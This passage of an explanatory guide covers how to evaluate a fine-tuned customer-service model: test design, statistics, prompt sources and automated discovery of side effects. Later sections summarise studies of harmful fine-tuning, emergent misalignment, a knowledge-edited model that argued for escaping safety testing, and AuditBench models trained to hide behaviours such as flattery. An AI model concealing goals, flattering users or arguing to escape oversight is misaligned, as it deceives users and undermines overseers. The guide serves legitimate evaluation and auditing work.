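| Random choice | 43.18 | 43.71 |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64 designs) | 52.65 | 57.05 |
| Strongest alterations first | 65.16 | 67.65 |
| Combinations that most often broke other models | 80.00 | 80.20 |

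About 90% of the failures recurred when the researchers ran them again, so random variation explains little of the result. The study covers only four open models of up to 8 billion parameters, and collecting the records from other models took hundreds of thousands of calls. A company that has tested earlier versions of its model already has such records. It can first run the cases where those versions failed, then the pairwise set. The pairwise set is still necessary because new training data may cause failures where earlier versions had none.

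### Keeping some axes hidden from the trainers

When trainers see which prompts a model failed, they will probably add similar examples to the training data. The score then rises even if the model has not become more robust in general. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside evaluators, recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk.

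Keeping the prompts private is not always enough, because trainers who know that the test includes misspelt questions can generate thousands of their own. The phone company can also hide whole axes from the trainers, or single values such as one of the four mixtures. It might show them the results for spelling and tone while a separate group tests length and place in the conversation. If all four improve after training, the gain is probably general, but if only spelling and tone improve, the model has probably learned to handle little beyond those two.

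An axis is no longer hidden once the trainers learn its results and act on them. If the separate group finds a serious fault, the company will have to tell the trainers anyway and then choose a new axis to hide.

### Where the prompts come from

The company can translate existing prompts, fill in templates, ask a model to write prompts, or use real messages. Most sets will need more than one source.

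| Source | Cost | Realism | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Moderate, since native speakers must check it | Natural if well adapted, but the requests come from elsewhere | Literal phrases, foreign names, changed meaning |
| Templates | Low per prompt once the template exists | Good wording, little variety in the requests | Values that don't fit, many near-copies |
| Model-written prompts | Low, plus human checks | Uneven | Unnatural mixing, wrong labels |
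| Real messages | Low to collect, high to anonymise and label | Highest | No reference answer, few rare cases |

Translating the same requests into every language makes differences between languages easier to interpret. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint safety test by AI safety institutes and other government bodies. They translated English prompts into nine languages, more than 6,000 prompts in all, and native speakers checked the results. Some prompts still kept English names, which made them mixed-language input, and others referred to Japanese media figures. The organisers concluded that literal translation is not enough and that each prompt needs adapting to the local culture.

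Leftover names make language switching especially hard to measure, because a name may itself prompt the switch. In the joint test, both models sometimes mixed languages in every language except English and French. The test does not show how much of this mixing came from the prompts.

Templates turn a few prompts into many. A phone company's template might read "My {product} was due on {date} and still hasn't arrived". A translator translates the sentence once, and a script fills the slots. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used this method for safety tests in *How I Aligned Your Model*. A model replaced the harmful words in an English request with labelled slots and translated the sentence around them. It then filled the slots with harmful terms, harmless terms, or country-specific terms such as the name of a local extremist group. A different model checked each stage. The process turned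 200 English requests into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages.

Olmo 3.1 32B complied with none of the 200 original English requests but with 13.7% of the translated variants. Llama 3.3 70B complied with 13.0% of the originals and 5.3% of the variants. Testing only in English would have made Olmo look safer than Llama, although it was less safe in other languages. The variants also differed from the originals in wording and in the terms that filled the slots, so language may not explain the whole gap.

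Local terms exposed some failures that translation alone had missed, but on average seven of the eight models complied less often with the localised prompts than with the translated ones. These averages are not directly comparable because the researchers used local terms only where they fitted. Localised prompts are better seen as a supplement to translated ones than as a harder version of the same test.

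The labels were less reliable than the wording. Safety experts who spoke the languages rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. GPT-OSS 20B refused 31.8% of the prompts labeled harmless, so some of those refusals may have been reasonable.

The total of 216,486 also overstates the variety, because all the prompts descend from 200 requests. Fifteen fillings of one template are closer to one test repeated fifteen times than to fifteen different tests. For the same reason, the variants of a request should not be split between the training and test sets. Neuwinger and colleagues divided their separate training collection by original request, so that no variant of a test request could enter the training data.

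Models can also write whole prompts, including mixed-language ones that are scarce in existing test sets, but they don't always mix languages the way people would. In the study of 16 language mixtures, native speakers found the questions more natural when the language other than English supplied the grammar, but the tested models scored slightly higher when English did. A developer who uses whichever version a model writes most easily may therefore get an unnatural test that inflates the scores.

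Some tools now automate most of this work. Anthropic's open-source tool Bloom takes a description of one behaviour and has a model write scenarios that might bring it out. In Petri, another Anthropic tool, one model questions another over several messages and a third scores the conversation. Another way to combine axes is to pair values that conflict, as Anthropic has done when testing models. One of its requests asks for advice on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, which sets business success against fairness.

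Writing prompts automatically takes less work, but a wrong label still does as much harm. In the template study, human experts disputed a third of the harmless prompts, even though these had already passed a model's check. The phone company should have people who speak the language read a random sample from each source, and should correct or drop the source if too many prompts are wrong.

Real messages are naturally worded and show which combinations are common, so the company can give those more weight. It has to remove personal details before using them. Anthropic describes a system that strips out private information before analysis, which a smaller company would have to build or buy. Real messages are a poor basis for comparing languages, because customers who write in Portuguese may ask about different things than other customers do. They also leave out people who gave up on the old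 model. If it answered badly in French, few French speakers will still be writing to it.

### Deciding when to stop

After several hundred prompts, most replies will resemble ones the company has already seen. It can estimate how likely the next prompt is to produce something new from the number of kinds of result it has seen exactly once. This is the Good–Turing estimate:

chance that the next result is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of prompts

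Suppose the company draws 500 messages at random, runs the model on them, and sorts the results into kinds such as "correct and in Spanish", "correct but in English" or "asks twice for the order number". If 12 kinds occurred exactly once, the next random message has about a 12/500 = 2.4% chance of producing a new kind of result.

If one of the 500 results is set aside at random, it is new compared with the other 499 only if its kind occurs once in the whole set. This is true of 12 of the 500 results, and the chance that a 501st prompt reveals a new kind is nearly the same, about 12 in 500. Another 500 prompts should therefore reveal at most about 12 new kinds on average, and the company can judge whether that is worth the time it takes to read the replies.

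*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this method to software testing from ecology, where it is used to estimate the chance that the next animal caught belongs to a species missing from the sample. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the estimate also puts an upper limit on the risk of an unseen error. If the company has found no dangerous replies, a dangerous reply would be a new kind of result, so the chance that the next prompt produces one is at most about 2.4%.

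The estimate assumes that the company draws all its prompts, including the next one, independently from the same source. It therefore does not apply to the 48-prompt covering array, whose prompts were chosen to differ from one another. Near-copies of prompts make the estimate too low. If the company ran every prompt twice at temperature zero, hardly any kind would occur exactly once, and the estimate would fall to about zero although the company had learned nothing more.

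Tools that choose each prompt based on earlier results also break the assumption. Böhme ran a program of this type, which looks for security faults by changing inputs that proved interesting, on six pieces of software for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as the runs went on. Those runs generated far more inputs than would be practical in a language model test, so the result is only mildly reassuring about a tool such as Petri.

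Five hundred prompts give only a rough figure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds whatever the mix of kinds. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error after N prompts is no more than

1/N + 2.42 · √( ln(4/γ) / N )

With 500 prompts, the error in the Good–Turing estimate is at most about 23 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The actual error is probably closer to one or two points, but guaranteeing an error of no more than two points would take over 60,000 prompts. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that a stopping rule based only on this estimate may stop too early when the sample is small.

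The company should also calculate the figure separately for groups it cares about. Suppose 50 of the 500 messages mix languages, and 6 of the 12 kinds seen once came from those messages. The next mixed-language message then has about a 12% chance of showing something new, compared with about 1.3% for any other message, so most of the next prompts should mix languages.

The estimated chance of seeing a new kind of reply depends on how finely the company sorts the results. Treating every wording as a separate kind would make nearly every reply new, while sorting only into "right" and "wrong" would bring the estimate to zero almost at once. Before it starts, the company should write down the categories and decide what chance of a new kind is low enough to stop.

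### What a finite set can support

A random sample of messages can be used to measure a model's behavior even though it leaves almost every possible message untested. An opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as precise in a country of 5 million as in one of 300 million. In the same way, 500 messages drawn at random from a source can be used to estimate how often the model replies in the wrong language to messages from that source, however many other messages are possible.

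A sample is much weaker evidence about rare faults. If a fault occurs at rate p, the chance of missing it in n independent prompts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses this relation to calculate what a test with no failures shows. If a fault occurs once in 100 prompts, a test of 299 prompts has a 5% chance of missing it. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 prompts requires about 3,000 for the same chance. If the phone company finds no failures in 500 prompts, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. With 100,000 messages a month, there could still be up to about 600 failures a month.

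A clean result is also weak evidence of whether training has reduced a fault that was already rare. Kaur asks whether a test of 520 prompts could show that a failure rate had fallen from 0.1% to 0.05%. A result with no failures is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it hardly helps to decide between them. By contrast, a single failure that the company can reproduce proves that the model can fail in that way.

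These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, so fifteen prompts made from one template should not count as fifteen. They also apply only to the source the prompts were drawn from. Results on prompts from ordinary customers in May are little evidence of how the model will respond to someone trying to make it misbehave, or to the questions that arrive in September when the company starts selling a new phone.

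## Comparing the model before and after training

Suppose the phone company runs its new prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and the share of Spanish questions answered in English falls from 10% to 2%. The drop could be due to chance or to different settings in the two runs. Even if fine-tuning caused it, the reason may not be that a model generated the answers, because training on answers written by the company's staff might have worked just as well.

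### Control runs

Four comparisons help to separate these explanations.

| Comparison | What changes | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, run again in the same session | No fine-tuning | The servers, settings or scoring changed between tests |
| Same prompts with human-written answers | Who wrote the answers | Any training on these questions would do the same |
| Unrelated model-generated data of equal size | The subject of the data | Any training on model-written text would do the same |
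| Same data with new random seeds | The seed | One training run was unusual |

If the rate also falls to 2% in a model trained on staff answers to the same questions, the company has no reason to attribute the improvement to the generated answers. The model may have learned from seeing Spanish questions answered in Spanish. If the rate falls only to 8%, something about the generated answers accounts for most of the improvement. It could be their length or accuracy, so the company should match the two sets on both where it can. Model-written answers are often longer, so the same number of examples can contain more training text.

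The source of the answers can matter a great deal. *Cortex* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on new information and also has it rehearse a fixed set of questions. GPT-OSS 20B's success at learning the new material fell from 89.5% to 21.4% when Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rehearsal answers instead of GPT-OSS 20B itself, and its MMLU score fell from 75.8% to 15.9%. Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. *InstructReplay* (2026) also kept the prompts fixed, and found that a model's own answers preserved its general performance better on average than the dataset's answers did. Models wrote both sets of answers in *Cortex*, so its result does not show whether human answers would do better or worse.

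Jerry Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used a control of this kind to study the side effects of harmful training data. The unmodified Qwen3.5 9B refused 87.1% of harmful requests, compared with 62.3% after fine-tuning on 6,000 subtly harmful answers to medical questions and 78.6% after fine-tuning on correct answers to the same questions. A researcher who compared the harmfully trained model only with the unmodified one would have attributed the whole 24.8-point drop to the harmful content, but refusals also fell by 8.5 points after training on correct answers. The test had only 35 requests, so that 8.5-point drop could be due to chance.

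As a control, the same study trained Llama 3.1 8B on a different subject, using prudent financial advice that a model wrote for 6,000 questions. The trained model behaved much like the version trained on correct medical advice. One test measured self-interest, meaning how often a model seeks more resources or influence than its task needs. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more on that test, so the subject could still have a smaller effect.

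### Running both models under the same conditions

Jerry Kaplan also compared each model with itself by asking every question twice. On the self-interest test, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points, although nothing had changed. Results for the unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers. A developer who compares today's fine-tuned model with last month's score for the base model could mistake either kind of variation for an effect of training.

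Testing a model only with reasoning switched on can hide a much larger effect. When three quarters of the medical training answers were harmful, Qwen scored only 1.2 points lower on the self-interest test than the version trained on correct answers. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points. The phone company should therefore compare its models in every mode it might offer.

A limit on reply length can create a false gain. In the Greek study, the Qwen model before fine-tuning scored 20.8 with a limit of 1,536 tokens, because it reached the limit on 670 of 1,000 questions. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it scored 77.2. The fine-tuned versions wrote much shorter traces, so at the lower limit the training could have appeared to add more than 50 points.

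The prompt should also stay the same, which can be difficult if the base model doesn't follow the format used in training. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small Qwen models on generated questions and answers about Bangladeshi law. Before training, the models answered 44.0% to 53.2% of Bangla questions mostly in English. Afterwards, they did so for 0.2% to 0.7%. But the base models received different instructions, because they hadn't followed the answer format in the training prompt. The fall is far too large to be chance, but the different instructions could explain some of it. Running the fine-tuned models with the base models' instructions would help show how much.

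The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends doing a small trial run before the full test and comparing its results with the developer's published scores. A large difference can reveal a fault in how the model is being run, such as a wrong chat template (the format that marks where each message starts and ends).

### Testing the answers that changed

If both models answer the same prompts, the company can ignore the answers that stayed right or stayed wrong and look only at the flips. Suppose training fixes 30 of its 400 answers and breaks 10, which raises the score from 81% to 86%. If training had no overall effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

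z = (fixed − broken) / √(fixed + broken) = (30 − 10) / √40 ≈ 3.2

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The exact probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 is about 0.2%.

A test that treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would give a z of only 1.9 for the same data. Most of the uncertainty in each score comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and both models faced the same ones. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), standard errors for the gains from fine-tuning were between 18% and 91% as large with pairing as without it. The paper gives a formula for the uncertainty in the change:

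standard error = √( fixed + broken − (fixed − broken)² / n ) / n

For the company, the standard error is √39 / 400, or about 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gain, from about 1.9 to 8.1 points.

When few answers change between right and wrong, the exact calculation is safer than the z formula. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives the example of a method that fixes 8 of 20 answers and breaks one. The z formula gives a probability of about 2%, but the exact figure is 3.9%.

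Repeating each question also makes the comparison more precise, because some flips are only random variation between attempts. With K answers per question from each model, the variance of the measured change is

(D + P / K) / n

where D is how much the true change varies between questions, P is the random variation in the two models' answers, and n is the number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case with 198 questions, where ten answers to each instead of one lower the smallest detectable change from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats help less and less, because they do not reduce D.

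Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models are compared, the variation between repeated answers to the same question (P) is usually larger than the variation between questions (D), so repeats are often worth running. On the 164 programming tasks in HumanEval, a difference between two typical models had to reach 11 points to be significant without pairing and 8 points with pairing. With both pairing and averaging over repeated answers, 2 to 4 points were enough. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeats because it changes the behaviour under test and, as Miller shows, can increase the variation between questions.

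### What an error bar should include

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on all similar questions. The second has a wider error bar because it also accounts for the chance of having drawn different questions. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark's questions but not on similar questions in general. The phone company needs the wider error bar because it cares about future customers.

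Related questions also make the error bar wider. If the company translates 100 questions into four languages, it has 400 prompts but only 100 independent groups. For MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems in ten languages, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points when treating every prompt as independent and 1.62 when grouping the translations of each problem. A simple way to account for the grouping is to resample whole groups many times and see how much the measured change varies.

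When a language model does the scoring, the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions add another source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring these choices made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications.

Jerry Kaplan reached a more reassuring conclusion, since the scoring model accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise in his comparisons. But he measured this by having the same model score the same replies twice, which cannot show how a different judge would have scored them. A judge that always scores slightly too low affects both models equally, so its error largely cancels in a comparison. The error does not cancel if fine-tuning changes the style of the replies and the judge is biased toward the new style. The company can check for this by having a second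 judge score a sample from both models.

### Rare faults and the number of prompts

The company may worry about a fault it has never seen, such as a reply that reveals another customer's address. If it finds no such fault in 300 independent prompts, it can be 95% confident that the fault's rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes how medical researchers use such limits for complications that have not yet occurred. The 1% limit applies to one fault chosen in advance. If the company checks the same prompts for 20 kinds of fault and finds none, a limit that holds for all 20 at once is about 2%.

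A few faults after training may not prove that training changed the model. If the base model has no faults on 300 prompts and the fine-tuned model has five on the same prompts, the exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.063. With six faults, the p-value would be 0.031.

Measuring a change in a rare fault takes many more prompts. The number needed for each model, without pairing, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

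where p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. For a fall in language switching from 2% to 1%, the result is about 2,300 prompts per model. A fall from 20% to 10% needs only about 200. Pairing can help if the same prompts cause the fault in both models, but even in the best case the company would need about 800 prompts to detect the fall from 2% to 1%.

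Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference in ordinary accuracy scores takes about 969 questions. Detecting a difference half that size takes four times as many. If the company can't run enough prompts, it should say how large a change its test could have missed. Suppose accuracy in Spanish falls by 1 point, with a standard error of 2. The loss isn't statistically significant, but the 90% confidence interval runs from −4.3 to +2.3, so the company can't rule out a loss of about 4 points.

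### How many training runs to compare

More prompts give a better measurement of one trained model, but they do not show whether another run on the same data would behave the same way. For that, the company needs repeated runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give this formula for the number of seeds in each condition:

n ≥ 2 · ( (1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ )²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, Δ is the difference to detect, and 1.28 gives 90% power. Their three Qwen runs had a σ of 4.4 points. Their largest single comparison showed a difference of 6.3 points, which would take about 11 runs of each kind to confirm. A difference of 3.2 points would take about 40. They did not have the resources for either. With 80% power, the required runs fall to about 8 and 30 of each kind.

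These figures are very uncertain, because three runs are too few to estimate σ well. Across the researchers' 95% interval for σ, the estimate of 11 runs could be as low as 3 or as high as about 400.

Other training setups can be much less noisy. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three runs on competition maths, with 32 attempts at each problem. By the same interval calculation, the true standard deviation could be as high as 1.9 points. A developer therefore can't use a noise figure from another project.

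If repeated training takes too much compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests measuring how much the score varies between the last few checkpoints of a single run. This takes much less compute, but those checkpoints all share the same starting point and order of examples, so the measurement would probably miss the kind of failure the Greek researchers saw, where one run in three scored far below the others.

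A small number of runs can also limit the conclusion. Suppose all three runs on generated answers outscore all three on human ones. If the source of the answers made no difference, a complete separation in either direction would still occur 10% of the time, in 2 of the 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three. With four runs of each kind, the chance falls to 2 in 70, or 2.9%. Testing three runs on the same 400 questions is also not equivalent to testing on 1,200 questions. *Can LLMs Recover Visual Evidence Lost to Token Compression?* (2026) recommends reporting uncertainty from the questions separately from variation between runs.

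Some changes need fewer runs. The Greek models' switch to reasoning in Greek was large enough to stand out after two or three.

### Correcting for many tests

A company that tests 20 axes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing has changed and the tests are independent. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, but it misses many real changes. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection against false alarms. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

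Suppose the company tests its six axes and gets the probabilities below.

| Axis | Probability, % | Holm limit, % | Benjamini–Hochberg limit, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Spelling | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Tone | 1.2 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Place in the conversation | 3.0 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Length | 20.0 | 2.50 | 4.17 |
| Channel | 60.0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Holm's method, which guards against even one false finding, accepts the first three changes. The Benjamini–Hochberg method also accepts the fourth, because it is designed to keep the average share of false findings below 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for changes that the company will retest, while Holm's method is better for a final decision about release.

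Either correction has to cover every test, including those that showed no effect. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that applies both methods to all comparisons, so a user can't correct only for the interesting ones. The Network's guide recommends writing down the plan before collecting any results, which also prevents a team from choosing its axes afterwards.

Mahadi and colleagues used McNemar's test with Holm's correction to compare the models before and after training, across 36 combinations of model size, exam and method of looking up the law. The gains for the two smaller models remained statistically significant. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, showed no detectable net gain because its Bangla scores mostly rose while several English scores fell. On the 2022 exam in English, without any legal text in the prompt, its correct answers fell from 32 to 23.

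### How measurements misled the Greek researchers

Statistics can't correct a faulty measurement, and a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report a series of such faults in their own work, several of which had led them to false conclusions.

| What they first saw | Cause | Check that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model repeated itself 29 times less | Its traces were shorter | Correlation with trace length |
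| Right answers marked wrong | Scorer misread Greek numbers | Reading the scoring code |
| Commonsense score down 3.0 points | Long answers | Asking for a single letter: up 1.7 |
| Greek reasoning 17.5 points worse than English | Easier questions in English | Same questions in both: +1.4 |
| Fine-tuned model ahead by 29.8 points on one test | Scorer used the last option mentioned | Scoring the requested answer line first |
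| Inflated logic scores | 175 of 450 questions overlapped with training data | Search for shared 13-word sequences |
| Fine-tuned model 0.6 points ahead in maths | Test translated by the model that wrote the maths traces | Human-translated questions: 1.1 behind |
| Missing answer lines at 1.1% instead of 24% | A default setting had turned reasoning off | Repeating a known result the same day |

Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, the reverse of the English convention. The scorer read 17.500 as seventeen and a half, and so marked five correct answers wrong. It could also read 3,5 as 35 and accept it when the right answer was 35. These errors changed the arithmetic score by less than half a point, but the effect would grow if more answers used the Greek format, so a model could lose points for writing numbers correctly in Greek. The phone company has the same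 problem with Spanish prices, and can test its scorer with a few dozen amounts in each format.

Changing the answer format can also cause errors rather than reveal existing ones. Asking for a single letter worked for the commonsense questions, but on the logic questions it lowered the base model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Before using a new format to dismiss a loss, a developer should check that the base model still performs well in it.

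Reasoning in Greek appeared to hurt performance because the comparison used different sets of questions. When the researchers kept the questions and the answer language the same and varied only the language of the reasoning trace, the remaining difference was 1.4 points, well within the noise.

The problem with length is harder to fix. The researchers tried three measures of how often a model got stuck repeating itself, and all of them mainly tracked the length of the trace. Dividing by length didn't help, probably in part because the number of phrase pairs that could match grows roughly with the square of the length, so even the rate per word rises in longer texts.

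They therefore redefined or dropped any measure of behaviour whose correlation with trace length was 0.6 or more in either direction, rather than reporting it with a caveat. This rule removed three of their seven original measures. They replaced the repetition rate with a comparison of how much each model wrote on the same question.

The threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A correlation of 0.59 would pass, although length could still explain about a third of the variation. One of the rejected measures had correlations from 0.44 to 0.85 depending on the model, so a developer who checked only one model might have accepted it. The rule can also reject a measure that reflects a real change, since a model that has learned to check its work will write more.

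Changing a behaviour directly can provide evidence that counting how often it occurs cannot. When the researchers penalised repetition during generation, the untrained model's accuracy fell by 0.4 points and the fine-tuned model's fell by 9.7. They conclude that the fine-tuned model's repetition was part of how it reasoned, although the penalty may also have suppressed words that any solution written in Greek needs to repeat.

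## Finding changes nobody thought to test for

For every test so far, someone first had to decide what to measure. The phone company tested language, spelling and tone because it had reason to think training might affect them. If the fine-tuned model has also started blaming the courier for every late parcel, none of those tests will show it. Someone could find this by reading both models' answers side by side, but that takes a long time, and readers tend to notice what they already suspect.

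In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) have language models do the reading, then check the models' reports with a blind test.

### How the automated comparison works

The pipeline first sorts a large set of prompts into groups by subject, such as late deliveries or refunds. Both models then answer every prompt under the same settings, so differences between their answers can't come from different prompts.

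For each group, a strong language model (GPT-5 in the study) reads 20 answers from each model and describes in no more than 100 words how the two sets differ. For the phone company, it might write, "Model 2 blames the courier for delays, while Model 1 gives a new delivery date." This description is still only a guess based on 40 answers.

A cheaper model then tests the guess. It receives the description and an answer to a prompt that played no part in writing it, with no indication of which model the answer came from. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of Model 1. In the real cases, the researchers collected between 120 and 400 ratings per description. They used these to calculate a quantity called the AUC:

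AUC = P(a Model 1 answer gets a higher rating than a Model 2 answer)

Ties count as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the description doesn't help tell the models apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Only descriptions that pass a significance test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction remain. GPT-5 then sorts these into themes, a step with no statistical check of its own.

The language model calls cost about 8 to 10 cents per description. A comparison with 200 groups therefore costs roughly $15 to $20, plus the cost of generating the answers.

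The blind test can confirm only fairly common changes. Suppose it uses 100 answers from each model, and the new model blames the courier in 11 of them while the old one never does. Even if the rating model spots every case, the p-value is about 0.03%. With 135 descriptions, the strictest limit is 5% divided by 135, or 0.037%, so 11 is the fewest cases that would pass. The limit is looser when many other descriptions also pass, but the test would almost certainly fail to confirm a habit that appears in one answer in a hundred.

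### Recovering planted behaviours

To test the pipeline, Pope and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a copy instructed to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Hindu or someone who wants a large following. They tried 36 personas, four times each, and looked for the planted persona in answers to prompts about the other 35.

In every run, at least one of the 35 groups produced a confirmed description that matched the planted persona. That standard is easy to meet, especially since the model that judged the matches agreed with human raters only 77% to 83% of the time (the two humans agreed with each other 77% of the time). On average, 65% of the groups revealed the persona, which is a more informative result.

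The rate varied widely between personas. A wish to influence the world showed up in 88% of groups. Support for gun rights showed up in 46%, because it only came out in response to prompts on related subjects. Opposition to LGBTQ rights showed up in only 10%, probably because the model tended to avoid expressing it at all.

These planted changes were also easier to detect than most effects of training. Their confirmed descriptions had an average AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 in the real cases.

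### Three real cases

The researchers then compared three models with modified versions of themselves. They prompted the models with statements about values and personality, openings of Wikipedia sentences to complete, and questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows how many groups produced a confirmed description, averaged over three runs, with the mean AUC in brackets.

| Change to the model | Values and personality (135 groups) | Sentence openings (50 groups) | Misconceptions (15 groups) |
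|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation of reasoning | 108 (0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Knowledge editing | 41 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

In the first case, DeepSeek had trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning traces generated by its R1 model. As expected, the distilled model analysed questions step by step and stayed on topic. Its expressed values had also changed. It described itself as an AI without personal goals, favoured human oversight, and rejected harm and deception more consistently. It agreed less often with statements against LGBTQ rights (down 32 percentage points) and against immigration (down 22). It also occasionally brought up Chinese political themes.

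Pope and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's model had learned these values from human feedback and passed them on with its reasoning. But training on almost any assistant's answers might have made Llama more focused and more cautious, which would be a simpler explanation. The original Llama had no training as an assistant, and its answers often turned into anecdotes or quizzes. A control run on another assistant's ordinary answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

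Knowledge editing changes chosen facts by altering a model's weights directly, without training on examples. The researchers made ten edits to Llama 3 8B, including one that changed the place of death of Abel Seyler, an 18th-century theatre director, to Tirana, Albania. They then ran a standard personality test, asking the model whether it would say each statement and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its first word. Across 135 traits, agreement changed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points. But when the models wrote full answers to the same statements, the pipeline confirmed differences in 41 groups.

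The edited model answered personal questions with psychological assessments that included diagnoses and rating scales. It also drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as exiles or political prisoners. The description of that last behavior had an AUC of 0.88 on the prompts that produced it.

The evidence that the edits changed the model's values is weaker. According to one description, the edited model treated isolation for safety testing as imprisonment and argued for escape. That description had an AUC of 0.58 in its own group and 0.49, no better than chance, in the others. The number of confirmed descriptions also depends on which model does the rating. For knowledge editing, the average per prompt set was 29.3 with the usual rating model, 16.7 with GPT-5 nano and 14.0 with Gemini.

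In the third case, other researchers had trained Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter. The pipeline found no differences in values or personality. But when completing sentences about real people and organisations, the model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or made mistakes. None of the descriptions mentioned Harry Potter.

### Choosing prompts and checking the descriptions

The unlearning case shows how much the results depend on the prompts. The researchers would have found nothing if they had used only the personality statements. The phone company should therefore use real customer messages in every language its customers write, including messages that mix languages, and add some requests outside its usual business.

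The study's settings also make some changes easy to miss. GPT-5 was told to focus on content more than style or formatting, so it could overlook a new layout. Each answer was capped at 112 tokens, which could hide longer replies or a switch into English near the end. These changes are better measured directly.

A confirmed description helps to tell the models apart, but parts of it may be false. "Model 2 blames the courier, apologises twice and avoids giving dates" could be confirmed because of the apologies alone. The company should count each habit separately on new prompts before it acts on any of them. It can also run the pipeline on two sets of answers from the same model. If that produces many confirmed differences, something is wrong with the setup.

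### Looking inside the model

Comparing answers reveals only the differences that the prompts bring out. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, compare the models' internal activations instead. They train a variant of the sparse autoencoder on 200 million tokens of general text to learn a single list of features for both models. They then estimate how strong each feature is in each model and use a language model to describe the features. The method requires both models' weights but not the fine-tuning data.

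After the researchers made three models forget dangerous knowledge about weapons, the method was 92% to 98% accurate at identifying which exam subjects the models had got worse at, compared with 47% for random guessing. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is known as emergent misalignment. In a model the researchers fine-tuned this way, the method detected 68.2% of the harmful behaviours. For a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, the general instruction dataset, it detected 92.9%, but GPT-4o scored 94.1% by guessing from the kind of training alone.

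The figures for harmful behaviour are less impressive than they look. In the insecure code test, the method raised no false alarms, and its accuracy equals the share of real effects it detected. Both can be true only if every item in the test was a real effect, so a method that always predicted harm would have scored 100%. The rates are also uncertain, since the paper's introduction gives 50% for the insecure code and 85% for Alpaca.

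Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compare tools more broadly in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if at least one was right.

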